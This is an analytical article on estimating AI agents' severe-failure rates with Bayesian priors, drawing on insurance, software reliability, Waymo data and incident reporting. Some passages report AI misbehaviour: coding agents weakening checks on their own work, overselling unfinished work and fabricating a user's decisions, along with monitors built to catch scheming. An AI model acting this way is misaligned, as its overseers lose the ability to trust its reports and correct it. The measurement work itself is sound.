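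Yanez, Guillén and Nielsen (2024), in *Weekly dynamic motor insurance ratemaking with a telematics signals bonus-malus score*, revised premiums every week. Their 641 drivers had no claims in 7,570 driver-weeks of telematics data. They therefore took 49 claims from the drivers' earlier records, smoothed each driver's claim rate with a Poisson-Gamma update, and assigned the result to every telematics week. This assumes the drivers had not changed. It also repeats the same few claims many times, so the paper probably overstates the statistical significance of hard braking.

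Yanez and colleagues gave each driver a score to predict the next week's hard braking. The score falls by 1 after a week without hard braking and rises by 5.5 with each event, between limits of −2 and 6. Two events raise it from the minimum to the maximum, and eight weeks without an event bring it back down. In a Poisson-Gamma update, by contrast, ten events in one week would permanently add 10 to α.

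For braking, the model with the capped score fitted the data far better than a Poisson-Gamma benchmark, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 2,335 against 7,974, where lower is better. This gap may overstate the score's advantage. A Poisson-Gamma model includes the plain Poisson model as a limiting case, so it should not fit much worse, yet for hard acceleration the benchmark's AIC was 7,994 and the plain Poisson model's was 7,842. A fairer comparison for braking is between two negative binomial models, one with the capped score (2,335) and one without it (3,453). The score still improves the fit considerably, although its predictions for held-out drivers had mixed results.

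Claim sizes bring a further difficulty. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?*, show that a standard model can reward a customer for reporting one more trivial claim. The model multiplies an estimate of claim frequency by an estimate of average claim size. After n claims with a total cost of s in t periods, the predicted loss is

a × (α + n)/(α + t) × (β + s)/(β + an)

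Here a is the claim size expected at the start, and α and β set the strength of the two priors. With a = 1, α = 2, β = 1 and one past claim, a second claim that costs almost nothing raises the frequency estimate by a third but cuts the size estimate by a third, so the predicted loss falls by 11 per cent. An AI operator insured under such a formula could lower its premium by reporting a trivial incident. Fixed weights, like those in the Toronto index, avoid this problem because an extra event at the same exposure always raises the total.

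### What drivers have and AI systems lack

Sequential updating suits drivers because a single trip can contain many countable events. Driver 2's aggressive trip on the secondary road, for example, had 146 readings in the tail layers. The device that counts the events also measures the exposure. Drivers also change slowly. In the Belgian data, claim frequency fell steeply over the first ten years of driving experience and levelled off only after about thirty. Insurers can also compare each driver with many others. Bayes Business School's *Pricing weekly motor insurance drivers’ with behavioural and telematics data*, for example, covers 19,214 drivers and 181.4 million kilometres.

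| What makes the method work for drivers | AI counterpart | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|
| Many countable events per trip | Severe failures per million sessions | Missing: the invented agent has two in 18 million sessions |
| Metered exposure | Logged sessions, task-hours or tool calls | Partly: operators can log use, but they rarely publish it, and sessions differ in risk |
| A fairly stable driver | One version of a system in a steady mix of uses | Mostly missing: the invented agent's version lasts three months |
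| A large portfolio of similar drivers | Many comparable AI systems | Partly: deployments are numerous, but they differ in use and may share a model and its faults |
| Claims against which to test the signals | Severe failures matched to records of use | Missing from public data |

An AI operator could fill the first gap by counting lesser failures, such as dangerous commands that a permission check blocks. The operator would then need to know how those events relate to severe failures. The Belgian data contained 1,477 claims by young drivers with a telematics box, enough to estimate how braking and distance relate to claims. The agent's two severe failures are far too few to estimate such a relation.

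## The prior when there are few failures or none

Suppose the new version of the invented agent completes its first 10 million sessions without a severe failure. The raw rate is zero, but the agent may still fail. The operator wants an upper limit that has a 95 per cent probability of being above the true rate. To calculate it, the operator sets aside the old version's record and looks for a prior that adds as little information as possible.

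Three candidates have β = 0, so they add no past exposure, and they differ only in α. Gamma(1, 0) is the *flat prior*, which gives every rate the same weight. Gamma(0.5, 0) is the *Jeffreys prior*. Analysts often call Gamma(0.01, 0) "vague", reasoning that α counts past failures and so should be close to zero. The weights in all three add up to infinity, so they are not probability distributions, but each becomes a probability distribution once it is updated on 10 million sessions.

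The table gives the 95 per cent upper limit per million sessions after 10 million sessions.

| Prior | No failures | One failure | Two failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Gamma(1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 2.91 |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(0.5, 0) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| "Vague", Gamma(0.01, 0) | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 2.79 |

The choice of prior changes the limit by 4 per cent when there are 20 failures, but by a factor of almost 900 when there are none.

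With no failures, the likelihood of a rate λ is e^(−λE). After 10 million sessions it is 0.05 for a rate of 0.3 per million, 0.90 for a rate of 0.01 per million and 0.99 for a rate of 0.001 per million. A clean record is therefore good evidence against high rates, but it hardly distinguishes one low rate from another, so the prior still largely determines their relative weights. A clean record also leaves α unchanged, so more clean sessions rescale the posterior towards zero without changing its shape.

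The "vague" prior is a strong assumption. After the clean record, half of the probability is on rates below 10⁻³¹ per million sessions, which implies that the agent will probably never fail. If the true rate were 0.01 per million, the agent would have a 90 per cent chance of completing 10 million sessions without a failure, and the operator would then publish an upper limit that is one-thirtieth of the true rate.

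Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described the extreme case in which α and β both approach zero. The posterior then approaches Gamma(n, E), and the prior seems to have no influence. With no failures, however, this posterior is Gamma(0, E), whose weights still add up to infinity, so it cannot be used to predict anything. Littlewood and Strigini used the flat prior instead.

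### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published counts from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, in five months the system had covered tens of millions of *trajectories* (records of agents working through tasks). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan.

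Turning this into a rate requires assuming that the monitor would have caught every top-level event. "Tens of millions" is also imprecise. If there were 10 million trajectories, a cautious reading, the limits are 0.30 per million with the flat prior and 0.19 with the Jeffreys prior, as in the first column of the table. If there were 50 million, they fall to 0.06 and 0.04. If the monitor caught only half of such events, every limit would double. Choosing the "vague" prior changes the limits much more than these uncertainties do.

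The prior matters just as much for a forecast. Suppose the agents run 10 million trajectories with no top-level event, then run another 10 million. The negative binomial formula gives a 50 per cent chance of no event in the second run with the flat prior, 71 per cent with the Jeffreys prior and 99 per cent with the "vague" one.

These limits apply to the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, not to severe failure as defined by harm. An agent that deleted a customer's database by mistake might never reach the top level. The 1,000 moderate alerts are enough to make the prior irrelevant, but they include deliberate tests, so dividing them by the number of trajectories would not give the rate of genuine misbehaviour.

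### How much exposure a target needs

An operator can also ask how many sessions it needs to show that the rate is below a target, written λ*. With the flat prior and n failures, the posterior is Gamma(n + 1, E). The probability that the rate exceeds λ* is then equal to the Poisson probability of seeing n or fewer failures if the rate were exactly λ*. Writing x for λ*E and setting that probability to 5 per cent gives

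- no failures: e^(−x) = 0.05, so x = 3.0
- one failure: e^(−x) (1 + x) = 0.05, so x = 4.7
- two failures: e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2) = 0.05, so x = 6.3

The exposure needed is x divided by the target. With the flat prior, a target of 0.1 per million sessions requires 30, 47 and 63 million sessions, the same as with the usual one-sided confidence limit, because the two calculations are identical. The Jeffreys prior lowers the three values of x to 1.9, 3.9 and 5.5. If the prior has a β above zero, the operator can subtract β from the exposure needed.

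If a version runs for only 18 million sessions before the developer replaces it, even a record with no failures can't support a target below 3.0/18, or 0.17 per million. An agent's true failure rate must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If the target is 0.1 per million, which requires 30 million sessions without a failure, an agent with a true rate of 0.05 has a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.01 has a 74 per cent chance.

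The best-known use of this arithmetic is a 2016 study of self-driving cars by the RAND Corporation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount its main figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3.0 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. The record that Google presented to Congress was then 1.4 million miles, according to Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from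 Road Testing*.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. This doesn't settle RAND's question, because the calculation assumes an unchanged system and no deaths, but Waymo's headline table combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND also used a national average for human drivers, whereas Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways.

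Waymo's record is now long enough to be informative about crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these than the human benchmark, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies that it had about three and human drivers would have had 58. The upper limit on the rate is 0.029 per million miles with the flat prior and 0.026 with the Jeffreys prior, both far below the benchmark of 0.21. For crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about 183, even the "vague" prior gives nearly the same limit as the others.

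In three cities Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, so the prior matters more. The rates below are per million miles.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human benchmark | Upper limit, flat prior | Upper limit, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars are below the human benchmark with either prior. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and about 15 per cent of the time they would have had none by chance. With the flat prior, the cars could still be worse than people there, and the Jeffreys limit is level with the benchmark. The "vague" prior gives a limit of 0.0004, which would make the cars more than 500 times safer than people, based only on the absence of about two expected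 crashes.

These limits treat the benchmarks as exact and each city as a separate case. Some may also rise later, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks it as unknown until it obtains the report. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Some targets are too strict to verify with any practical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that a passenger aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft.

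A prior can make up for a short failure-free test only if the assessor was nearly convinced before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider software that must have a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failing, and that has passed a 1,000-hour test. They look for Gamma priors that would justify accepting the software after the test. Under one of these, Gamma(0.11, 837) with exposure in hours, the chance of lasting a million hours is 46 per cent before the test and 50 per cent after it. Under another, Gamma(0.5, 332,333), the chance is already 49.9 per cent before the test.

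They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software alone. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plants needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI operator could similarly cap the payments an agent can make without human approval. The agent itself would then need to meet a less strict reliability target.

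Another approach is to test the parts separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified example, three sensors are tested in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance of this is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, rather than 1,000, to reach the same estimate.

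The saving depends on failures being independent, and Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt that they are. Programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several together helps less than one would expect from multiplying their failure probabilities. The problem could be worse when another copy of the same model checks an AI agent's work.

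### Choosing a prior

The flat prior has the advantage of agreeing with the standard confidence limit. If the operator fixes the exposure in advance, that limit will fall below the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the true rate is. BMW's framework also uses the flat prior. In another of its examples, 2,000 hours of lane-keeping without a failure give an estimated rate of 1/2,000 per hour, whereas the raw rate is zero.

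The objection to a flat prior is that treating every possibility equally doesn't determine a single prior, because "flat" depends on how one describes the problem. A prior that is flat over failure rates is far from flat over the average number of sessions between failures, although each quantity determines the other. A prior that is flat over the logarithm of the rate is Gamma(0, 0), which doesn't give a valid posterior distribution when there are no failures.

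Jeffreys' rule removes this dependence, so the posterior is the same whether the analyst works with rates, times between failures or logarithms. It weights each rate in proportion to the square root of the *Fisher information*, a measure of how well the data can distinguish that rate from nearby rates. For a Poisson count the Fisher information is E/λ, so the weight is proportional to λ^(−1/2), which is Gamma(0.5, 0).

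The Jeffreys limit gives a weaker guarantee. If the true rate is 0.2 per million, the agent has a 14 per cent chance of showing no failures in 10 million sessions, and the limit of 0.19 per million would then be too low. When the true rate is below 0.19, the limit is never too low, so the errors roughly balance over a range of rates. That is acceptable for an analyst who makes many estimates, but less so for a regulator worried about one system.

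Nuclear risk analysts often have a rough estimate of how frequent an event should be but don't know how far to trust it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823, describes a prior for this situation, called the *constrained noninformative prior*. The analyst supplies only a mean, μ, and the prior is Gamma(0.5, 0.5/μ), which keeps the α of the Jeffreys prior and sets β to produce the chosen mean. Because α is only 0.5, the prior looks easy for the data to override.

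A Gamma prior with shape 0.5 is not weak when its mean is very low. A mean of 0.01 per million sessions gives Gamma(0.5, 50), which is what the Jeffreys prior would become after 50 million sessions without a failure, though the operator never ran those sessions. If the operator had applied this prior to the old agent, which had two failures in 18 million sessions, the posterior would be Gamma(2.5, 68) and the 95 per cent upper limit would be 0.08 per million. That is below the observed rate of 0.11 per million.

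An expert can base a prior on design reviews, pre-release tests and experience with similar software, as well as on a mean. Suppose an expert thinks the new agent's rate is as likely to be above 0.07 per million sessions as below it, and gives it only a 5% chance of being above 0.3. Those two judgements determine a Gamma(1, 10) prior. A flat prior updated on 10 million sessions without a severe failure gives the same distribution, so one way to test the expert's confidence is to ask whether they are as sure as someone who had started from the flat prior and watched those sessions.

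The weakness is that the prior includes beliefs the expert did not state. Gamma(1, 10) also gives a 5 per cent probability to rates below 0.005, simply because the curve has that shape. This would hardly matter with many failures, but with none it affects the answer. Littlewood and Strigini call getting such beliefs out of people "a non-trivial exercise".

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

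Zhao and colleagues base their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, on this objection. They argue that an assessor may have good grounds for saying "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is below 0.01", but rarely for specifying a whole prior distribution. The method requires only the limited statement. The assessor then reports the least favourable posterior that any prior consistent with that statement can produce.

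Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the rate is at most ε, the developer's engineering goal. After seeing no failures, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is below a looser limit p. The worst prior is the one that makes this confidence as low as possible while still giving probability θ to rates of at most ε.

1. The opponent must put the share θ somewhere between zero and ε. A clean record favours low rates, so the least helpful place is ε itself.
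2. The opponent puts the remaining share, 1 − θ, just above p. Below p it would support the claim, and far above p the clean record would quickly discredit it.

The worst prior therefore has only two points. The update multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

posterior odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)E)

A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If the assessor of the new agent is 90 per cent sure that its rate is at most 0.01 per million, the odds start at 9 to 1. To claim a rate below 0.1 per million, the assessor needs enough clean sessions for the odds, multiplied by the exponential, to reach 19 to 1. That takes 8.3 million sessions, or 57 million if the assessor starts only 10 per cent sure.

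After 10 million clean sessions, the various priors give the following limits.

| Prior | What the assessor supplies | 95% upper limit (per million sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Nothing | 0.30 |
| Jeffreys | Nothing | 0.19 |
| Constrained noninformative | A mean of 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Constrained noninformative | A mean of 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Expert's Gamma(1, 10) | Two percentiles | 0.15 |
| Conservative inference | 90% belief in a rate of at most 0.01 | 0.08 |
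| Conservative inference | 50% belief in the same | 0.30 |
| Conservative inference | 10% belief in the same | 0.52 |

The flat prior seems the best default for a limit that an operator publishes, because outsiders can check the limit without accepting anyone's opinion. An operator who claims a limit below the flat-prior one should publish both, with the evidence for the difference.

The conservative method can require less testing or more, depending on how confident the assessor is beforehand. Zhao and colleagues apply it to RAND's problem, where the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as people, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, while an assessor who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

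The method also prevents some overclaiming, because no amount of clean driving can support a limit below ε. The assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate, so the opponent can always leave the share θ at ε.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the flat prior's requirement rises from 275 to 435 million. The increase is so large because the opponent can now move the share θ from ε to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, where a death is very unlikely. They set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, to allow for events such as a burst tyre on a motorway. The floor had no effect before the death, but raising it to 10⁻¹² would now lower the requirement to 0.9 billion miles.

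The methods still give different answers when there are more failures. For 43 deaths and a limit 20 per cent below the human rate, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 6.4 billion miles are needed with a uniform prior, 6.3 billion with a Jeffreys prior and 79 billion with conservative inference.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much more testing is needed when the prior is only partly specified. They considered software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. With a uniform prior on its chance of failing on each demand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99 per cent confidence that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges and assumed the worst-case prior consistent with them. The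 requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, roughly nine-tenths of which make up for the assumptions they had dropped.

They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. Take the assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the agent's rate is at most 0.01 per million sessions, after 10 million clean sessions. The prior that is worst for the claim that the rate is below 0.3 gives an expected rate of 0.012, but another permitted prior gives 0.014. An operator who reused the worst-case prior for a regulator's limit to decide how much money to set aside for compensation claims would set aside too little.

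The hardest input to justify is θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on formal checks of simple safety subsystems, and on how often earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the last of these. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A θ of 90 per cent would therefore need eight successes in a row. With the flat prior, it would take 300 million clean sessions to establish that one earlier agent had a rate below 0.01 per million, and 2.4 billion to do so for eight agents. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues called how to support strong enough prior beliefs "an unsolved problem".

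## Counting severe failures and measuring use

The Poisson-Gamma update treats the failure count n and the exposure E as exact. For a deployed AI agent both are estimates, and an error in either causes an error in the estimated failure rate. More data eventually outweigh a poor prior, but they don't correct for a monitor that misses failures or a usage figure that mixes safe work with risky work.

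### Undetected failures

Suppose the operator detects each severe failure with probability p, independently of the others. The detected failures then form a Poisson process of their own, with rate λp, and the likelihood of n detected failures is proportional to

(λp)ⁿ e^(−λpE)

The agent's failure rate and the monitor's detection rate appear only as a product, so we can't tell from the record whether two detected failures in 18 million sessions came from a fairly safe agent with a good monitor or a much more dangerous agent with a bad one.

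If the operator knows p, the update becomes Gamma(α + n, β + pE), so imperfect detection has the same effect as reducing the exposure. The table shows this update for the invented agent, starting from Gamma(1, 2).

| Chance of detecting a failure | Posterior | Mean (per million sessions) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gamma(3, 20) | 0.15 | 0.031 to 0.36 |
| 0.8 | Gamma(3, 16.4) | 0.18 | 0.038 to 0.44 |
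| 0.5 | Gamma(3, 11) | 0.27 | 0.056 to 0.66 |
| 0.2 | Gamma(3, 5.6) | 0.54 | 0.11 to 1.29 |

Usually the operator has only a rough idea of p. Suppose it believes that p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and it collects a thousand times as much data, with 2,000 detected failures in 18 billion sessions. These data put λp at 0.111 per million sessions, give or take about 4 per cent. But λ could still be anywhere from 0.14 per million, if p is 0.8, to 0.56 per million, if p is 0.2. This fourfold range remains however much data the operator collects, because its belief about p acts like a prior that more sessions can't override.

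Better detection can also make an agent look more dangerous. If a new monitor raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, the recorded rate doubles even though the agent hasn't changed. Late reports make the agent look safer. If only half of all failures are reported within a month, the latest month's 10 million sessions should count as 5 million until the other reports arrive. The invented agent's posterior would then be Gamma(3, 15), with a mean of 0.2 instead of 0.15.

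Some industries have estimated p. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

The overlap between two channels can be used to estimate p. Suppose an agent's monitor finds 12 severe failures, customers report 10, and 6 are on both lists. If the channels work independently, the monitor caught 6 of the 10 failures that customers noticed, so its p is about 0.6 and the true total is about 12/0.6, or 20. The two lists together contain 16 failures, which leaves about four that nobody found. However, both channels seem likely to notice the same conspicuous failures, such as a crashed database, and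 miss subtle ones, such as a slightly wrong payment. If they do, the estimate is too low.

Two failures are too few to give a useful overlap. The operator can instead insert staged failures into the monitor's input and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 14 out of 20, a flat prior on p, the probability that the monitor catches a failure, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.48 to 0.85. The ends of that range differ by a factor of less than two, instead of four. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the staged failures resemble real ones, and the operator can stage only the kinds it has thought of.

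### False alarms and audits

A monitor also flags sessions in which nothing went wrong. If an agent has one severe failure per million sessions, and its monitor catches every failure but also falsely flags one session in 10,000, then a million sessions produce one true flag and 100 false ones. About 1 per cent of flags are then correct. At the invented agent's observed rate of 0.11 per million, the same monitor would raise about 900 false flags for every true one.

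Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't help. Over 18 million sessions the monitor would raise about 1,800 false flags, with a standard deviation of 42, so two true failures would be too few to detect against that variation. The operator would also need to know the false-flag rate to within about 0.1% of its true value.

The remedy is *audit sampling*, in which reviewers select a sample of sessions and examine each closely enough to establish what happened. The flagged sessions are the easiest to cover, since reviewers can read all 1,800. At ten minutes each, that would take 300 hours, which is manageable for a company with millions of customers.

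Finding the failures that the monitor missed is much harder. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged sessions at random and find no severe failures, the flat prior gives an upper limit of 300 per million sessions, about 2,700 times the agent's observed rate. To lower the limit to 0.3 per million, they would have to read 10 million sessions without finding a severe failure.

An audit is more efficient if it concentrates on suspicious sessions. Many monitors give each session a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose 20,000 sessions fall just below the threshold, and reviewers read a random tenth of them and find one severe failure. The best guess is that the whole group contains ten, because each session had a one in ten chance of being read. In the Gamma update, the operator multiplies this group's exposure by p = 0.1, as it would for any other imperfect detection, but here it knows p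 because it chose the fraction to review.

The single find would raise the invented agent's estimated failure rate to six times the original figure. The flagged failures contribute 2/18, or 0.11 per million sessions, and the monitor's near-misses add 1/1.8, or 0.56. The new estimate is very uncertain, since with a flat prior the 95 per cent interval for the near-miss contribution runs from 0.13 to 3.1. Reading the other 18,000 sessions would show how many failures the near-misses contain, but it would take 3,000 hours. The operator would still have to assume that the unaudited low-scoring sessions contain few failures.

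Reviewers also need records detailed enough to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by braking for no reason, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They describe a fuller log that records the software version, inputs and driving conditions for every decision.

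An intervention can destroy the evidence about whether it was needed. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. An AI operator has the same problem when a permission check stops a payment.

### What counts as severe

The definition of "severe" can change a rate far more than any of these corrections. One attempt to measure misbehaviour in ordinary use had a language model review 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from a research group's internal work. The model checked for *overselling* (giving the user a false impression that work is finished or tested) and *monitor evasion* (weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission). A model from a different developer was then used to challenge every verdict of "severe",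 to remove false alarms.

Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9 per cent contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8 per cent contained severe overselling. The first figure is 19,000 per million sessions, about 170,000 times the invented agent's rate of severe failure. Most of that gap must come from the definition of "severe", since the study counted a case as severe if it was either consequential, such as pushing unreviewed code into live use, or flagrant, such as inventing evidence.

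In one flagrant case, a planning tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up the user's decisions, wrote them into a file and presented them as the user's own. The user objected and the file was withdrawn, so the damage was slight, and the case wouldn't count as a severe failure under a harm threshold. Conversely, the judge was instructed not to call an honest mistake severe, but some honest mistakes could count under a harm threshold. For example, an agent that misreads a log and honestly reports a destructive change as safe can cost its customer a great deal of money.

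The judge also had to answer "not severe" when in doubt, and a transcript often doesn't show how much a skipped test mattered. Omissions, such as a required review that never took place, were harder for it to detect than active misconduct. The measured rates therefore depend on a p that differs between kinds of failure.

The rate of evasion also depends on which sessions count as exposure, because many coding sessions have no review process for the agent to evade. If only a quarter of the sessions had one, an overall rate of 1.9 per cent would be 7.6 per cent among those sessions. One user, whose instructions contained detailed review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases of evasion.

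If an operator records the size of each loss and the type of harm, not just whether the event passed its threshold, people who define severe failure differently can recount the same events. An insurer, for example, could count only losses above $1 million.

### Incident databases and lawsuits

Someone without access to an operator's logs has to rely on public records. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Incident 1697 concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. This is a serious abuse, but the software made no error, so the incident wouldn't belong in a count of the system's failures.

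Collections of AI incidents record events but not how much the systems were used. They depend heavily on what journalists cover and what volunteers submit. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. One person has compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so a change in that person's habits could look like a change in how often incidents happen. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and some definitions include near misses.

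Trends in incident counts are hard to interpret. *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the insurance broker WTW found incidents rose by about 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, or by a factor of about 2.25 over the two years. The failure rate could still have fallen if use grew faster than incidents, or if journalists became more interested in AI and reported more of its failures.

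*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) gives the main figures from a September 2026 report in which RAND researchers compared incidents with litigation. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84 per cent) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60 per cent) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

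Neither the incidents nor the lawsuits are a sample of what goes wrong when a company uses an AI agent. A deepfake usually comes from a system that did what its user asked, and a copyright suit concerns events before the model was in use. Excluding these leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Even if all of them were relevant, they are spread over many systems, with no measure of how much each system was used. Sellers (2026) reported in October, in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, that companies deploying AI "barely register in the data yet".

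Counts of lawsuits also differ by source. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI in the United States from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). That is almost three times as many as in the database RAND used.

Each insurance claim has a date, an amount and a policyholder, but the insurer Allianz says that AI losses are "frequently underreported" (Hinton 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Many are filed under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers don't yet have a way to track them. Claims data don't measure exposure either, because insurers can't see which models their clients run or what they use them for (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation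 and Adoption*).

### Reporting laws

Legal duties to report should raise p, at least for the worst events. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025, while California and New York were considering bills. Both states have since passed laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes their deadlines and effective dates.

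| Law | Events that developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" at developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
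| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Most high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

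California sets a very high threshold for a "critical safety incident". These incidents include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows that such a catastrophe has become more likely. An office agent that sends $200,000 to the wrong account would meet none of these conditions. For most systems, California's record will probably contain no incidents, so an estimate based on it would depend almost entirely on the prior.

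The EU's threshold is lower, since one death or one case of serious harm is enough. But the stricter deadlines apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of changes to the AI Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the package as a way for Brussels to gain time. The resulting regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not delay the powers over general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). In November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

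These laws require developers to report events, not usage, so they could improve the count of failures but would leave the amount of use unknown. Penalties also complicate the count. Wei and Heim observe that a reporting system designed for learning can fail if people who come forward expect a fine, and that few systems serve both learning and accountability. If a regulator used the reported rate to punish operators, the rate might therefore fall because operators were reporting a smaller share of failures (a lower p). Requiring developers to report usage each quarter, whether or not anything went wrong, would improve estimates more than shortening the deadline for reporting events.

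### Units of use

Operators have usage data, but they must choose a unit, and their choice can decide whether a system seems to be getting safer. A *request* is one call to the model. A *conversation* or session contains many requests. A *task* is a piece of work a customer wants done, and an *hour of autonomous work* is an hour the agent spends acting without supervision.

Suppose a new version of an agent takes on longer jobs. The number of sessions and tasks stays the same, requests and autonomous hours triple, and the expected number of severe failures doubles from one to two a month.

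| Unit | Use per month, old version (millions) | Use per month, new version (millions) | Failures per million, old | Failures per million, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 600 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Sessions | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tasks | 14 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Autonomous hours | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

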